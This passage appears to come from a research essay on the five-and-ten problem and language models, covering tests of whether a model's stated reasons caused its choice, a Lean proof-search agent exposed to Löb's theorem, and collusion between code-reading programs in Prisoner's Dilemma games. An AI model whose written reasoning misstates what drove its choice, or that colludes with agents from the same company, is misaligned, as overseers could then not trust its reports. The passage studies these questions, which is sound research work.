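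The first possibility is a real concern because GPT-5.2's predictions on the ethical dilemmas carried information about its eventual choice before it had written any reasoning. The failures that Mayne and colleagues found are also relevant, because if a model can't tell which change to the contracts would have altered its choice, its stated reason for rejecting one of the contracts is doubtful.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how likely it is to defect and what kind of opponent it thinks it is facing. The same method could show the order of events in more detail by tracking a model's leaning towards each contract and its estimate of the second contract's value.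 If the model was nearly certain to choose the first contract before that estimate fell, the fall can't have caused the choice, but if the estimate fell first, it might have.

Researchers could also stop the model just after it writes that the second contract must be flawed, delete that sentence from its reasoning, and let it continue. If the model then chose the second contract much more often, that would show that the sentence had affected the choice. This would test only the effect of the written sentence, since the model might still represent the contract as flawed without it.

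### An agent that acts on machine-checked proofs

The most literal way to give a language model the five-and-ten problem is to make it part of a proof-search agent. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. One could build an agent in which a language model suggests proofs and a short controller acts only on those that Lean accepts:

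```
A():
1   ask the language model for a proof of
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
2   if Lean accepts the proof and x > y, return 5
3   otherwise, return 10
```

This agent meets most of the premises of the Löbian argument. The controller always takes the five when it receives a suitable proof. An implication in Lean, like the material conditional, holds whenever its first half is false. The controller's code is short enough to state in full in Lean, and Lean's logic is strong enough for Löb's theorem to apply to it.

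The argument from Löb's theorem assumes that the agent's search will find a proof of P if one exists. A language model may miss such a proof, and nobody can prove that it won't. So "if P is provable, A takes the five" doesn't follow from the code, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent most likely takes the ten by default.

A cautious designer could accidentally make the missing premise true by adding a backup in which the controller checks every possible proof of up to k characters if Lean rejects the language model's proof. Any proof of P within that length would then make A take the five, whatever the language model suggests. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem would then apply, so for large enough k there would be a proof of P.

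The backup search never has to run, so its impractically long running time may not protect agents of this kind after all. The search's presence in the code is enough to make P provable, and a language model that knows Löb's theorem might write the proof directly. Lean would accept the proof, and the agent would take the five at once. It is unclear how long this proof would be.

The controller is as biased as program A. A controller that accepted the first valid comparison, whichever action it favored, would probably receive the obvious proof that the ten is better. Asking first for a proof that some action brings ten dollars would also prevent the mistake, as it does for modal UDT.

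Research on programs that read each other's code already combines some of these parts. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check what happens when such programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. One of the programs, DupocBot, follows the same rule as FairBot, so two DupocBots cooperate if their search limit is high enough. Some other results rest on unproven assumptions about proof length, and Lean has checked only that the results follow from those assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues also settled a problem, left open in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), about DupocBot and a related program.

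Each program then received only partial information about its opponent, which is more realistic for AI systems that may know only that they come from the same company. In these experiments, more information led to more cooperation. The players were formal programs, not language models.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) evaluates language models in a game where each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code and then cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

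A model could do well or badly at these games without being prone to the five-and-ten mistake. DupocBot needs a proof about what its opponent will do, but it never works out what its other action would have earned, which is where the agents that take the five go wrong. To test for the mistake, researchers could give a language model the code of U and of the controller with its backup search, ask for a proof that Lean will accept, and see whether the model finds the proof that costs the agent five dollars.
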